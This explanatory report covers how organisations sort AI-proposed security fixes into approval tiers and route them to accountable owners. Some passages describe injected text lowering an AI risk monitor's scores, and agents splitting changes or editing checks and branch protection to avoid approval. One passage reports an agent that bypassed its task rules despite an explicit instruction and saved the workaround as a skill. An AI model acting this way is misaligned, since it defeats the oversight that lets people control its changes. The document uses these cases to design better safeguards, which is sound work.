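# Who should approve security changes proposed by AI: service owners, platform owners and the risk of rubber-stamping

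## What AI systems propose, and why someone must approve it

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that lets an attacker do something the system's owner never allowed, such as reading private files or running their own program. Remediation means removing or blocking that flaw, either with a patch, which corrects the software, or with another change, such as a firewall rule that keeps the attack from reaching the software. AI models now find large numbers of flaws and draft fixes for them. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), a set of recommendations from the company that makes the Claude models, describes how this changes a developer's work from understanding a bug and writing a fix to verifying a fix that has already been written. Verifying is faster, but it is also much easier to skip, so it matters who does it and for which changes.

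### From a finding to a verified fix

Six steps lie between the first report of a flaw and its disappearance.

1. Finding: a model, a scanning tool or a person reports a suspected weakness.
2. Validation: someone checks that the weakness is real, ideally by carrying out the attack on an isolated copy of the system.
3. Proposed change: the model drafts a specific fix, and automated tests run against it.
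4. Approval: a person with the authority to do so accepts the change, rejects it or sends it back.
5. Deployment: engineers or their tools put the change into effect on the running systems.
6. Verification: a fresh test on the live system confirms that the attack no longer works and that ordinary use still does.

A commercial service from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, follows most of this chain. Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues explain in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* that one AI agent maps which web requests reach which parts of a customer's code, and other agents then search those parts for flaws. A validation stage gives each flaw a risk rating, which rises if the affected route carries heavy traffic or shows signs of probing. The service then proposes a code patch and, where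 the evidence supports one, a firewall rule to reduce the exposure while engineers review the patch. Each proposal must pass checks that run outside the model before the customer receives it. For a firewall rule, these include a trial against made-up requests that imitate normal traffic. Cloudflare's staff also validate the output.

The model cannot apply anything it proposes. Techzine's *Cloudflare addresses vulnerabilities with AI service* reports that a human must approve both the patch and the firewall rule. According to Cloudflare, however, if a customer has authorised the service to defend its site, Cloudflare deploys the firewall rules itself. In that case, a human gave approval earlier, without seeing the particular rule.

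Even after approval, a patch can sit in the source code without running anywhere. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that the company found this gap in its own systems.

### Patches, network changes and identity changes

A patch is a change to software. It may correct the organisation's own code or update a dependency, which is a component that somebody else wrote and the organisation's software relies on. Java, a programming language that many large companies use, provided an example in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that a security startup used AI to help uncover a bug in Java, and that Oracle, which owns Java, then released an update. Every organisation running the old version then had to replace it.

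Network changes alter which machines can reach each other, and by what path. Firewall rules allow or block traffic, and routing rules determine its path. Segmentation divides a network into compartments so that an intruder in one cannot move into the next. DNS translates names into the numerical addresses that machines use. In an example from Red Hat, a business software company, an automated workflow responds to a flaw that has no patch yet by moving the vulnerable machine onto an isolated network and tightening its firewall. It lifts both restrictions once a patch arrives.

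An identity change alters what people and programs are allowed to do. It can affect permissions, credentials (passwords, keys and other secrets that prove identity) or sign-in policy, such as a requirement to use a security key. The simplest case is revoking a key that may have leaked, which Red Hat lists as a containment measure. Any program that still relies on the old key immediately stops working, including programs that people had forgotten about.

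### An invented example: the invoicing service

The following case is invented. A company runs an invoicing service that makes previews of the invoice files customers upload. An AI system examining the code finds that a specially built file can make the preview program copy other files from the server into the preview, where the attacker can read them. One of those files holds the service's cloud credentials, the secret key it uses to sign in to the storage and computing power the company rents. The key belongs to a cloud role, a named set of permissions that programs can use. Two other services, one for monthly reports and one for archiving, share that role and its key.

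The AI system proposes three changes:

- (a) a code patch, so that the preview program refuses such files;
- (b) a firewall rule that blocks the upload path, the web address to which customers send their files;
- (c) new credentials for the shared cloud role, and narrower permissions for it.

The patch closes the hole, and the firewall rule protects the system while engineers test and install the patch. Neither stops an attacker from using a key they have already copied, so new credentials are needed too. Narrower permissions would limit what someone could do if they stole the new credentials.

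Each change could also break something. The patch might reject legitimate invoices. The firewall rule will stop legitimate uploads because it blocks all uploads. New credentials will lock out the reporting and archiving services until someone gives them the new key, and the narrower permissions may remove one that only the archiving service used.

### What a wrong fix costs, and what waiting costs

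This became a public issue in November 2026, when outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. Microsoft traced its trouble to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun deploying in the summer, but did not say what the fix was for. Apple cited an internal update, and JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug. The record does not support blaming all of the outages on hurried security patches. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the Trump administration saw no sign of a link between them.

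The evidence is firmer for the NSA outage, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed to patching after an alert about flaws in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the web. According to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also connected botched patches to the week's bank outages. Forlini quotes Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, on how such failures happen: "The person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." This is one executive's opinion, not the result of an investigation, but it describes the invoicing case rather well, because the invoicing code doesn't show what the archiving service does with its permissions.

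But waiting for approval is also risky. Attackers use AI too, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that it is measurably changing the pace at which vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, and working attacks can follow within hours. Anthropic therefore advises organisations to automate patching wherever they can accept the risk of an outage, arguing that manual approval adds delay and "delay is now the primary risk". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, whom Forlini also interviewed, accepts some disruption for a similar reason. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is a nuisance but better than letting it collapse.

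The disagreement is about whether leaving the flaw open or applying a fix that goes wrong is likely to do more harm in a given case. Anthropic's advice leaves a good deal of room for human judgement, since its condition about acceptable outages requires someone to decide what is acceptable. The same document also tells organisations to decide in advance who can authorise emergency steps such as rotating a credential or blocking a network path.

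### The service owner, the platform owner and the working rule

Two roles matter most for that judgement. The service owner is the person or team accountable for one application and for what happens when it breaks. The platform owner is the person or team accountable for something many services share, such as the network, the sign-in system or cloud permissions. A large company may have hundreds of service owners and several platform owners, with different owners for the network and the sign-in system. In a small company, one person may hold both roles.

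Under a common working rule, the service owner approves patches to the service and the platform owner approves network and identity changes, because the approver should be able to foresee the damage a change could cause and be responsible for it. Approvers tend to be careless when someone else will have to deal with the damage. But making them responsible doesn't help if they lack the knowledge to spot a mistake. A service owner knows, for example, which odd file formats the biggest customers send, and a platform owner knows, or can look up, which other services depend on a role.

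This is a working rule, not a published standard. In ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, the change authority is whoever may authorise a given change. The current version does not specify who that is. ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* lists a delegated team, a peer review, an automated check and, for high-risk changes, business stakeholders as possible change authorities.

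In the invented case, the approval rule sends the patch to the owner of the invoicing service, and the firewall rule and cloud role to the platform owner. Sending the patch to the service owner is easy to defend. Sending the other two changes to the platform owner is harder to defend, because the service owner's team will hear from customers who can't upload an invoice. The approval rule assigns changes by type, but the reason for it is based on who sees and bears the damage, and these criteria can lead to different approvers.

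### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Most approval procedures still rest on three classes of change that organisations used long before AI proposed any. Metro State's university guide, *Change Enablement*, defines them. A standard change is routine and low-risk, follows a documented procedure and is authorised in advance, so nobody assesses it afresh each time. Atlassian's *ITSM for high-velocity teams* gives the examples of adding storage and replacing a failing router with an identical one. A normal change is scheduled, assessed in proportion to its risk and authorised. An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, for example to resolve a major incident.

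Many organisations have a change advisory board, a group that reviews more significant changes and advises on them or, in some cases, approves them. In ServiceNow, a widely used program for managing change requests, a normal change needs two levels of approval, while an emergency change goes directly to the board's approval group, according to ServiceNow's *Change types*. Older practice led people to believe that every change had to go before the board. ITIL's current version corrects this and, according to Metro State, encourages organisations to distribute authority through peer review or automated testing to keep work moving.

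AI proposals don't fit these classes well. A standard change is authorised in advance because it is the same every time, but a model's patch is new code every time, even when the flaw is routine. Many AI proposals therefore fall into the normal class and wait in a queue for approval. Anthropic warns that a two-week approval cycle for patches to live systems "is itself a security risk". Classing all these proposals as emergencies would avoid the queue, but it would make the emergency procedure the usual one.

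Separation of duties, a safeguard that predates AI proposals, means that whoever proposes a change may not also approve it. Accountants apply the same principle when they keep the person who requests a payment from signing it off. With AI proposals, both the model and an engineer who ran it, tidied up its patch and submitted it are on the proposing side, so a second person should approve the result. Separation of duties cannot guarantee that this second person examines the change before approving it.

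### More proposals than reviewers

The best public measure of the workload is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own number. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from a research group that tracks AI trends, shows how fast the catalogue has grown.

| Period | New CVE entries | Of these, high or critical severity |
|---|---|---|
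| November 2025 | 3,009 | 1,245 |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 |

November 2025 was a quiet month, so comparing against it makes the rise look larger. The rise is a little more than fourfold against the 2025 monthly average of just under 4,000. The catalogue gained 106,057 entries from January to November 2026, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025.

AI is the main suspected cause of the increase in reported vulnerabilities. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, attributes most of what the company sees to AI-assisted searching. The increase may be levelling off. November's total was only about 1 per cent above October's, and *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a report that Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, sees signs of a peak. Even if the total stayed at this level, reviewers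 would still have several times their previous workload.

These figures are only a rough guide to how many proposals one company will have to review, partly because reporting habits differ between organisations. No company runs all the software in the catalogue, so its own queue is much shorter. But flaws in a company's private code, like the one in the invented invoicing service, usually never get a CVE number, and one flaw can produce several proposals. Attackers use only about 1.4 per cent of the flaws, by VulnCheck's count, and KIberblick reports that this share has held steady. Because the total has doubled, the number of flaws under attack has doubled too.

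Human checking has not kept up with the number of vulnerabilities AI finds. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the company's programme for securing important software, reported more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities and said that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch them. Five months into the programme, only 9.8 per cent of the findings had reached the maintainers of the affected projects, according to VulnCheck, and Anthropic named human triage and review as the limiting step. Software makers also pass work on to their customers by releasing many fixes at once. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly release in July 2026. Forlini notes that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

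Few organisations can hire on that scale, and asking existing approvers to go faster invites approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which adds severity scores and product details to CVE entries for others to use, fell behind despite working faster. It processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would stop trying to analyse every entry. It now prioritises entries that meet set criteria and lists the rest as "lowest priority", but acknowledges that the criteria may miss some flaws with a serious impact.

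## Sorting proposed changes into approval tiers

Reviewers who can't examine every proposal closely have to choose which ones to focus on, as NIST did with its catalogue entries. For AI proposals, this means sorting changes into approval tiers. All changes in a tier need the same kind of human decision before they take effect. In May, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK on AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as editing files or changing settings. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions. Each organisation still has to work out which of its own changes are high-impact.

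### Published schemes

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of Amazon Web Services' Agentic AI Lens guidance on running AI agents, sorts an agent's actions into tiers by impact and reversibility. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent takes them without human involvement. Notify actions carry medium risk, so the agent proceeds but an operator is notified. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and require a person's explicit approval first. Software enforces these tiers at the gateway between the agent and the systems it acts on, so the agent can't bypass approval.

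AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, the security advice in the same collection, is stricter. It lets an agent read data without approval, but even a low-risk write (a small change to data or settings) needs one reviewer. Higher-risk operations, such as deleting data, need stricter approval, which can mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. A small, reversible firewall change could therefore need a reviewer under this page but not under the other AWS page.

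*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses five criteria to set the maximum autonomy for each action in security work: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone can undo it, how quickly the decision must come, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action. Ghanem argues that reversibility matters most because it limits the harm an error can do. An AI-written patch may go live without individual approval if it has passed reliable automated tests, starts on a small part of the system and rolls back automatically when something breaks. Otherwise a person must approve it, and a person must always approve code that handles sign-in, encryption or permissions.

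*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts changes by reversibility alone, into five classes from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). It puts every change to access, credentials or availability in R3, where the agent must ask for approval each time.

| Scheme | Sorts by | May go ahead without individual approval | Needs a person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, reliability advice | Impact and reversibility | Low-risk reversible actions; medium-risk actions with notice | High-risk or irreversible actions |
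| AWS, security advice | Type of operation and risk | Reading | All writes, with stricter approval for risky ones |
| Ghanem | Five criteria | Actions within limits that an accountable person set in advance | Severe or hard-to-undo actions, if there is time for review |
| Waghmare and Sufi | Reversibility | Actions with no effect, or that the agent can fully restore | Everything else, though a pre-approved budget can cover actions that someone can make good at a known cost |

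The schemes differ most in how they treat small writes, and that choice measurably affects both how often people are interrupted and how many attacks are stopped. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of AI agents doing general tasks and counted how often different rules would have paused the agent to ask a person. Pausing only for high-severity actions would have caused 1,087 pauses in the 1,209 harmless runs and stopped 9 of the 29 attacks in which the researchers could identify the harmful action. Pausing for every write would have raised the pauses to 1,895 and the attacks stopped to 18.

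A third rule also required approval when an agent that had already read data tried to contact an unapproved outside address. It stopped all 29 attacks with only nine more pauses, whereas extending approval from high-severity actions to all writes took 808 extra pauses to stop nine more attacks. The third rule's improvement came entirely from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so it may not carry over to other settings.

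### Five steps from a proposal to a tier

1. Identify what the change affects: which software, data, network paths and permissions will be different afterwards.
2. Estimate the blast radius, which is everything that could stop working or become exposed if the change is wrong.
3. Test the reversibility, which is how fast and how completely someone can undo the change.
4. Note the exposure: what an attacker can do while the proposal waits.
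5. Assign the tier.

Effects that don't break anything are easy to miss. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades harmful actions by AI agents on a scale that accounts for whether an action gives someone lasting access, as well as whether it is reversible and reaches beyond the user's own files. Excessive permissions rarely cause an outage, so nobody may notice them until an attacker uses them.

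To estimate a change's blast radius, the person or tool sorting it needs a list of everything that depends on the changed resource. In the invented invoicing case, access logs can show which services use the shared cloud role, but a week of logs would probably miss the reporting service, which runs once a month. If nobody can produce a reliable list, the sorter should assume a large blast radius.

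Reversibility needs to be tested in practice, because an undo command can fail or do damage of its own. Waghmare and Sufi count a change as fully restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever made the change can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file wiped out a colleague's later edits in all eight tests that included such edits. Deleting a database table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

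Another problem is that undoing a security fix brings the weakness back. In the invented case, restoring the old cloud key would reconnect the archiving service, but it would also let in anyone who had copied the key. So there is no safe way to undo the key change, even though a technician could undo it in a minute.

The exposure should set the deadline for a decision but should not lower the approval tier, because that would give the most urgent changes the least scrutiny, however much they could break. Ghanem does allow urgent actions without individual approval when the decision must come faster than a competent person can review it, provided the accountable person has set limits beforehand. Ghanem describes the actions inside those limits as ones the organisation can reverse in tolerable time. If an urgent proposal doesn't qualify, narrowing its scope can often make it qualify. A firewall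 rule that blocks one suspicious sender for an hour needs less scrutiny than one that blocks every upload until further notice.

The last step combines the guidance in the AWS pages into four tiers. The criteria in the right-hand column are a suggested starting point, and a hospital would set them differently from a games company.

| Tier | Decision before the change takes effect | Changes that belong there |
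|---|---|---|
| Automatic | None on the individual change; a log records it | Nothing that users or other services rely on changes, and undoing it is immediate |
| Notify | None on the individual change; the owner hears at once | Part of one service changes briefly, with a tested automatic undo |
| Single approval | One named person approves | One service changes substantially, with a known way back |
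| Strict approval | Two people approve | Several services change, no safe way back exists, or someone gains lasting access |

The automatic and notify tiers still depend on human decisions, because someone approved those types of change in advance and set their limits. A change that fits several rows goes in the strictest of those tiers.

### The worst attribute or a weighted score

Many organisations would rather combine ratings into one score than apply the strictest row. In another invented case, a company rates each proposal from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe) for blast radius, difficulty of undoing it and new access granted. An AI system proposes deleting an encryption key that protects one old archive. The proposal rates 1 for blast radius, which is small, and 1 for new access, because nobody gains any. It rates 5 for difficulty of undoing it, because nobody can ever read the archive again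 without the key. The average is (1 + 1 + 5) / 3, about 2.3, the same as for a routine change rated 2, 2 and 3. Doubling the weight of the 5 only raises the average to 3.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) compared two approval rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. Half were faulty: 63 should have been blocked and 24 sent to a reviewer. One rule refused an action if any check raised an alarm. The other added up the alarms, using weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 from a software vendor's published example, and refused at a total of 0.6. This second rule let through 56 of the 63 cases it should have blocked and all 24 that needed review, because a single alarm adds at most 0.45 to the total and so can't trigger a refusal by itself.

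A lower threshold fixes this. Zabolotnii proved that, for yes-or-no alarms that can each occur alone, the two rules agree on every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, which is 0.25 here. Any single alarm then triggers a refusal, so the score works as a worst-attribute rule instead of an average.

The single-alarm rule let through none of the faulty cases, but only after Zabolotnii had used those same cases to improve its checks. On 79 faulty cases written independently by another company's AI model, the rule and the score with its corrected threshold each let through 35. Neither way of combining alarms can catch a fault that none of the checks cover.

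There is a reasonable argument for keeping a score as well, because a security change can be moderately risky in several ways at once. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) describes a procedure from the bank Santander's AI laboratory for deciding which job roles to automate. The procedure sets a limit of 0.70 on each of four risks. A role that scores 0.65 on all four passes every limit, yet few people would call it safe. The procedure therefore also sets a tighter limit of 0.60 on the weighted average of the risks, so a human continues to supervise that role.

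The two methods work together if the score can only raise a tier. The worst attribute then sets the minimum scrutiny, and a high total can add to it. Reviewers will see more changes than they would under averaging, and some of those changes will turn out to be harmless. Making changes safer, for instance by adding a tested way to undo them, is a better way to reduce that load than averaging, which lowers the score without removing the danger.

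### Sorting by effect when infrastructure is code

The working rule depends on telling patches apart from network and identity changes, which is harder when a company uses infrastructure as code. Many companies now describe their networks and permissions in text files this way, and a tool such as Terraform creates or alters the real systems to match. A proposal to open a firewall then looks just like a patch, because it is a few changed lines in a file, submitted through the same review program. Sorting by file type would put the firewall change in the wrong tier and probably send it to the wrong approver.

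A patch can also change permissions without changing a permission file, for example by altering the code that decides which customers may see an invoice.

Terraform can list what it will create, alter or delete before it makes any changes. This list, called a plan, is a better basis for sorting proposed changes than the edited file. Spacelift's *Plan policy*, the documentation for a tool that checks plans, notes that only checks at this stage can examine the actual changes to the systems.

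Open Policy Agent's *Terraform*, a tutorial for a widely used rule-checking program, includes a sample policy that combines a score with an absolute bar, much as the worst-attribute argument suggests. A plan may go ahead automatically if it scores below 30 and changes no permissions. It gets 1 point for creating a server, 10 for deleting one or for creating an auto-scaling group (a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand), and 100 for deleting such a group. Creating one group and one server scores 11 and passes, while creating three groups and a server scores 31 and needs review.

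Copying the sample unchanged would be a mistake, though. It gives points for only two types of resource, so a plan that only opens a firewall scores 0 and passes. Its permission check matches only the resource type "aws_iam", but Terraform's real permission types have longer names, such as "aws_iam_role", so the check would miss a real permission change. These are simplifications in a tutorial, but they are a good example of Zabolotnii's missing checks.

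Open Policy Agent warns that some values in a Terraform plan stay unknown until Terraform applies the change. When the tier depends on one of those values, the change belongs in the higher tier.

### Fixed rules should assign the tier

AWS recommends assigning approval tiers by fixed rules rather than by the risk rating of the AI system that proposes the change. Using that rating would save work, but a model that reads untrusted text, such as a bug report from a stranger, may encounter instructions to call the change low-risk. AWS would allow a model's assessment as an optional input that the rules check again.

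Some evidence supports this concern. Zabolotnii cites a research deployment in which a language model scored each agent action for danger from 0 to 10, and a person had to decide on anything scoring 3 or more. When the researchers inserted a fake message from the user, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and the score fell below 3 in 12 of 30 runs. A proposing model can also be wrong without any tampering. If it lacks the information that the archiving service uses a permission, it will leave that service out of both the fix and the risk rating.

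The risk labels supplied with tools aren't a safe basis for assigning approval tiers. Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels on 481 tools for AI agents with those in their own registry, and 118 differed. For 20 tools, the supplied label would have let an agent act without asking where the registry required approval, and for 41 it would have required approval where the registry didn't. But the registry isn't a reliable standard either, because fixed rules can be consistently wrong. One of the two researchers, working with AI suggestions, reviewed 148 of its ratings, agreed with 75 and rated 67 more severely.

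How a system treats changes that match no rule is therefore important. Waghmare and Sufi put unrecognised actions in their most severe class, while the Open Policy Agent sample gives them no points. The severe default is much safer for security changes, and complaints about it will soon show which rules are missing. A model's opinion can still be useful if it can only raise a change's tier.

The rules also need an accountable owner. Ghanem places this owner outside the team that builds or runs the AI, and has them set the thresholds and record each decision to let the system do more alone. A useful record lists the type of change, its tier, who made the decision and which events reopen it. A new version of the AI model should be one of those events, because the evidence for trusting the old version may not apply to it. AWS also recommends checking the approval figures periodically for signs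 that reviewers are tired.

### Splitting bundled proposals

AI systems often present all the fixes for a flaw as one proposal. The proposal for the invoicing service contains three changes, and the third is really two, because it replaces the cloud role's credentials and narrows its permissions. If one person approves the whole bundle, the urgent new credentials must wait until someone finds out which permissions the archiving service needs. More likely, the approver will accept the narrower permissions without that check because the credentials are urgent.

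Each part that can take effect alone should therefore become a separate proposal with its own tier. These proposals need a shared reference and a stated order, since the reporting and archiving services must receive the new key before anyone switches off the old one. When two parts work only together, the pair takes the tier of the riskier part.

An agent can also avoid the approval rules by splitting a change into smaller ones, perhaps unintentionally because it works in small steps. Terrakube, another tool for running Terraform, offers a sample rule that pauses for approval when a plan makes more than five deletions or has a high risk score. If six deletions were split into two plans of three, each plan would stay within the deletion limit. The sorting rules should count proposals together when they concern the same flaw or system and arrive within a set period, such as a day.

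### Changes to the AI agent itself

Some proposals would alter the system that makes them. An agent might ask for permission to restart servers or suggest removing a check that keeps rejecting its patches. The immediate effect can be tiny, but approving such a proposal affects every change the agent makes afterwards.

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sets out a separate three-tier scheme for these changes. Minor edits to an agent's instructions and adjustments to its logging need only automated tests. Connecting a new tool, restructuring the instructions or adjusting the model's settings also needs review by a colleague. Giving the agent more autonomy or a new category of tool, changing its model or altering its safeguards needs approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. Ghanem is stricter, requiring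 that a human always decide whether to change the agent's limits, replace its model or disable a control, though a machine may draft the change.

Some changes in the lowest AWS tier may be riskier than their placement suggests. A logging adjustment could switch off the only record of what the agent did, and a one-word edit to an instruction can change "never" to "rarely". Here too, the tier should depend on the change's effect, and any edit that weakens a record or a limit should go in the highest tier.

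Zabolotnii gives an example of what can happen without such a class. An open-source system let an agent save new skills and refine them without review. Its developers reported that the agent found a way around the rules of its task environment and used the workaround despite an explicit instruction not to. The system then stored the workaround as a reusable skill, and later refinements made it more effective.

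Changes to the approval process belong in the same class. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades opening a request to change code as reversible, merging the change as semi-reversible, and changing branch protection as "risk-amplifying". Branch protection settings determine which checks code must pass before it is merged, so an agent that can edit them can remove the need for approval.

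### Eight changes, sorted

The changes below are all invented. The letters mark the proposals for the invoicing service, with (c) split in two.

| Proposed change | Blast radius | Way back | Exposure while it waits | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record suspicious uploads without blocking them | None for users | Switch it off | Attacks go unnoticed | Automatic |
| Block one attacking address for an hour | A few users of one service | Expires by itself | The attack continues | Notify |
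| (a) Patch the preview program | Invoicing service | Reinstall the old version, which brings back the flaw | Attackers can read server files | Single approval |
| (b) Block the upload path | All invoice uploads | Remove the rule within minutes | Attackers can read server files | Single approval, with a short deadline |
| (c) Issue new credentials for the shared cloud role | Three services | None that is safe | A stolen key keeps working | Strict approval, with a short deadline |
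| (c) Narrow the role's permissions | Three services | Restore the permissions | A thief could do more with a stolen key | Strict approval |
| Edit a Terraform file so that a scanning tool can read all company storage | All stored data | Remove the access, though copied data stays copied | Some flaws stay hidden | Strict approval |
| Let the AI agent apply firewall rules without asking | Every later firewall rule | Withdraw the permission, then check every rule it applied | Urgent rules wait for a person | Agent change: several approvers, including a technical lead and a business owner |

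## Finding the right approver

An approval tier sets how many people must decide on a change, but someone still has to work out who they are, which is slow in a large company. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a vendor's survey of 300 security and IT professionals. About half of them spend at least as much time coordinating fixes, which includes looking for owners, as analysing risk.

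### Where ownership is written down

Four kinds of record can help identify who should approve a proposal. A service catalogue lists each application and the team accountable for it. A code-ownership file lists who should review changes to which files. Cloud records include owner tags, which label a server or database with its owner, and a log of who created or altered it. An on-call rota shows who is currently responding to faults.

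Ownership catalogues go out of date because people fill them in by hand and then change jobs. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at Facebook that suggests owners for software and data. Among roughly 100,000 scheduled data jobs, ownership changed about 10,000 times in four months, partly because the company was cleaning up its records. An owner could be a person, a team or an on-call rotation, and could differ between code review and incidents. A catalogue used for approvals therefore needs a separate entry for who approves security changes.

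On GitHub, where many companies keep their code, the ownership file is called CODEOWNERS. When someone proposes a change to a listed file, GitHub automatically asks its owner for a review. The rules in GitHub's *About code owners* leave several gaps:

- The request doesn't block the change unless an administrator has made owner approval compulsory.
- If a line lists several owners, approval from any one of them is enough.
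- If a line names someone who doesn't exist or lacks access, GitHub assigns no owner.
- Anyone with permission to edit the code can approve changes to files that have no owner.

A misspelt name in the ownership file can remove the intended approver without anyone noticing. Anyone who can edit the file can also choose their own approver, so GitHub advises giving the file an owner too.

Listed owners don't always take part in changes to their files. Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, took one recent change to an owned file from each of 162 popular open-source projects. A listed owner had reviewed, approved or merged about 40 per cent of these changes. The researchers didn't check which projects made owner approval compulsory, so the figure shows how often owners take part, not how often rules were broken, and companies may well be stricter. They also found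 that 79 per cent of the individual owners were not among their project's 100 most frequent contributors. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person can be accountable for code that others write, but ownership files and code history will often point to different people.

Cloud records are even patchier. In the organisation that Gilat and colleagues studied, nobody used the standard owner and team tags. Their AI system searched tickets, code history, logs and staff directories instead, and found at least one verified owner for 99 of 100 cloud resources. A general-purpose AI agent that knew nothing about the organisation found one for 89. The two did equally well at finding people named in a resource's own records. For resources without such a record, the specialised system found 117 of the 123 known people who worked directly on them, and the general agent found 47.

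The researchers work for a security company, tested one organisation, and counted only people that at least one of the two systems found. A bigger problem for approvals is that the system looks for people with a strong tie to a resource, and building or repairing something doesn't give a person authority to approve changes to it.

An engineer who spends a month submitting AI-written patches to one service may appear in the code history as its most active contributor. A tool that uses that history to find owners could then suggest the engineer as the approver of their own submissions. The routing system should exclude everyone involved in proposing a change before it ranks candidates to approve it.

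### When the records disagree or name nobody

When ownership records conflict, the simplest remedy is to trust them in a fixed order. Gilat and colleagues describe commercial tools that use a manual correction if there is one, then the catalogue, then owner tags. For approvals, the code-ownership file could come after the catalogue, with recent activity used only as a lead. The on-call rota doesn't belong in this order, because the engineer on duty may know whom to contact but have no authority to approve the change.

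In the invented invoicing case, suppose the catalogue lists the billing team, while the code-ownership file names an engineer who moved to another team last spring. The patch goes to the billing team's lead, and someone corrects the file. The shared cloud role has no owner tag, and the log shows only that an automated setup program created it. A default owner for each kind of shared resource solves this. If the catalogue makes the cloud platform owner responsible for every shared role, there will always be someone to review the change.

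The search for an approver should end with one person, even when a team is the owner. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that reviews at Meta were slow when engineers assigned them only to a team, because each member could leave the work to the others. In a randomised trial covering 12,500 code authors, Meta's software added one reviewer to such requests, picked at random from the three it rated most suitable. Time in review fell by 11.6 per cent, and the researchers found no sign that reviewers rushed.

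### OpenAI's Defense Factory

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on routing AI-found flaws to their owners. The company ran a security sprint with more than 250 people across more than 100 service areas, and gave it priority over everything except critical business operations. The sprint became a permanent process that OpenAI calls the Defense Factory. AI agents list the company's systems, look for flaws, try to reproduce them, send them to owners, and draft and test patches. People review the consequential changes.

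At first, OpenAI staff had to find the right team for each flaw themselves. OpenAI then put its service and ownership information into a form that agents could use. The agents labelled and routed issues in batches and left ambiguous cases to people, and the share of ownership assignments accepted rose to 90.6 per cent. Teams started urgent repairs before the list of owners was complete, and they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day.

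Duplicate findings were a problem early on, so OpenAI paused routing until it got better at spotting them. It eventually identified 37 per cent of findings as duplicates. Without this step, two owners could receive the same flaw as separate proposals and approve conflicting fixes.

The agents also tried to reproduce each flaw on a running copy of the affected service, and succeeded for 19.5 per cent of findings. The other findings weren't all false, because some tests failed only because the copy lacked a component it needed. After this validation, the false-positive rate was 0.81 per cent. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all the patches, and the company rolled back 0.53 per cent of them.

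Follow-up checks then showed that merged patches were not yet running on all the company's machines. OpenAI expanded these checks after a small trial and began commenting on each issue when a check confirmed the fix. OpenAI was still working out how to allow for normal deployment delays, so it did not let the software reopen issues automatically.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open about approval |
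|---|---|---|
| 90.6% of assignments accepted | Routing usually reached someone who took the issue on | Whether that person examined the patch |
| 37% of findings duplicates | Merging reports spares approvers repeated work | Whether they spent the saved time on review |
| 19.5% reproduced at runtime | These flaws were real | How owners treated flaws nobody could reproduce |
| 0.81% false positives after validation | Few validated flaws were imaginary | Whether the fix for a real flaw was right |
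| 0.53% of fixes rolled back | Few fixes caused trouble that made someone undo them | Whether other fixes failed to close the flaw or did damage that nobody noticed |

These are good results for finding, routing and repairing flaws, but they provide very little evidence about the quality of approval. OpenAI doesn't report how many patches its reviewers rejected or corrected, or how long they spent on them. If nearly all the model's patches were sound, approving everything unread would have produced the same low rollback rate as examining every line. OpenAI also reports percentages without counts, so outsiders can't work out how many patches each reviewer had to review.

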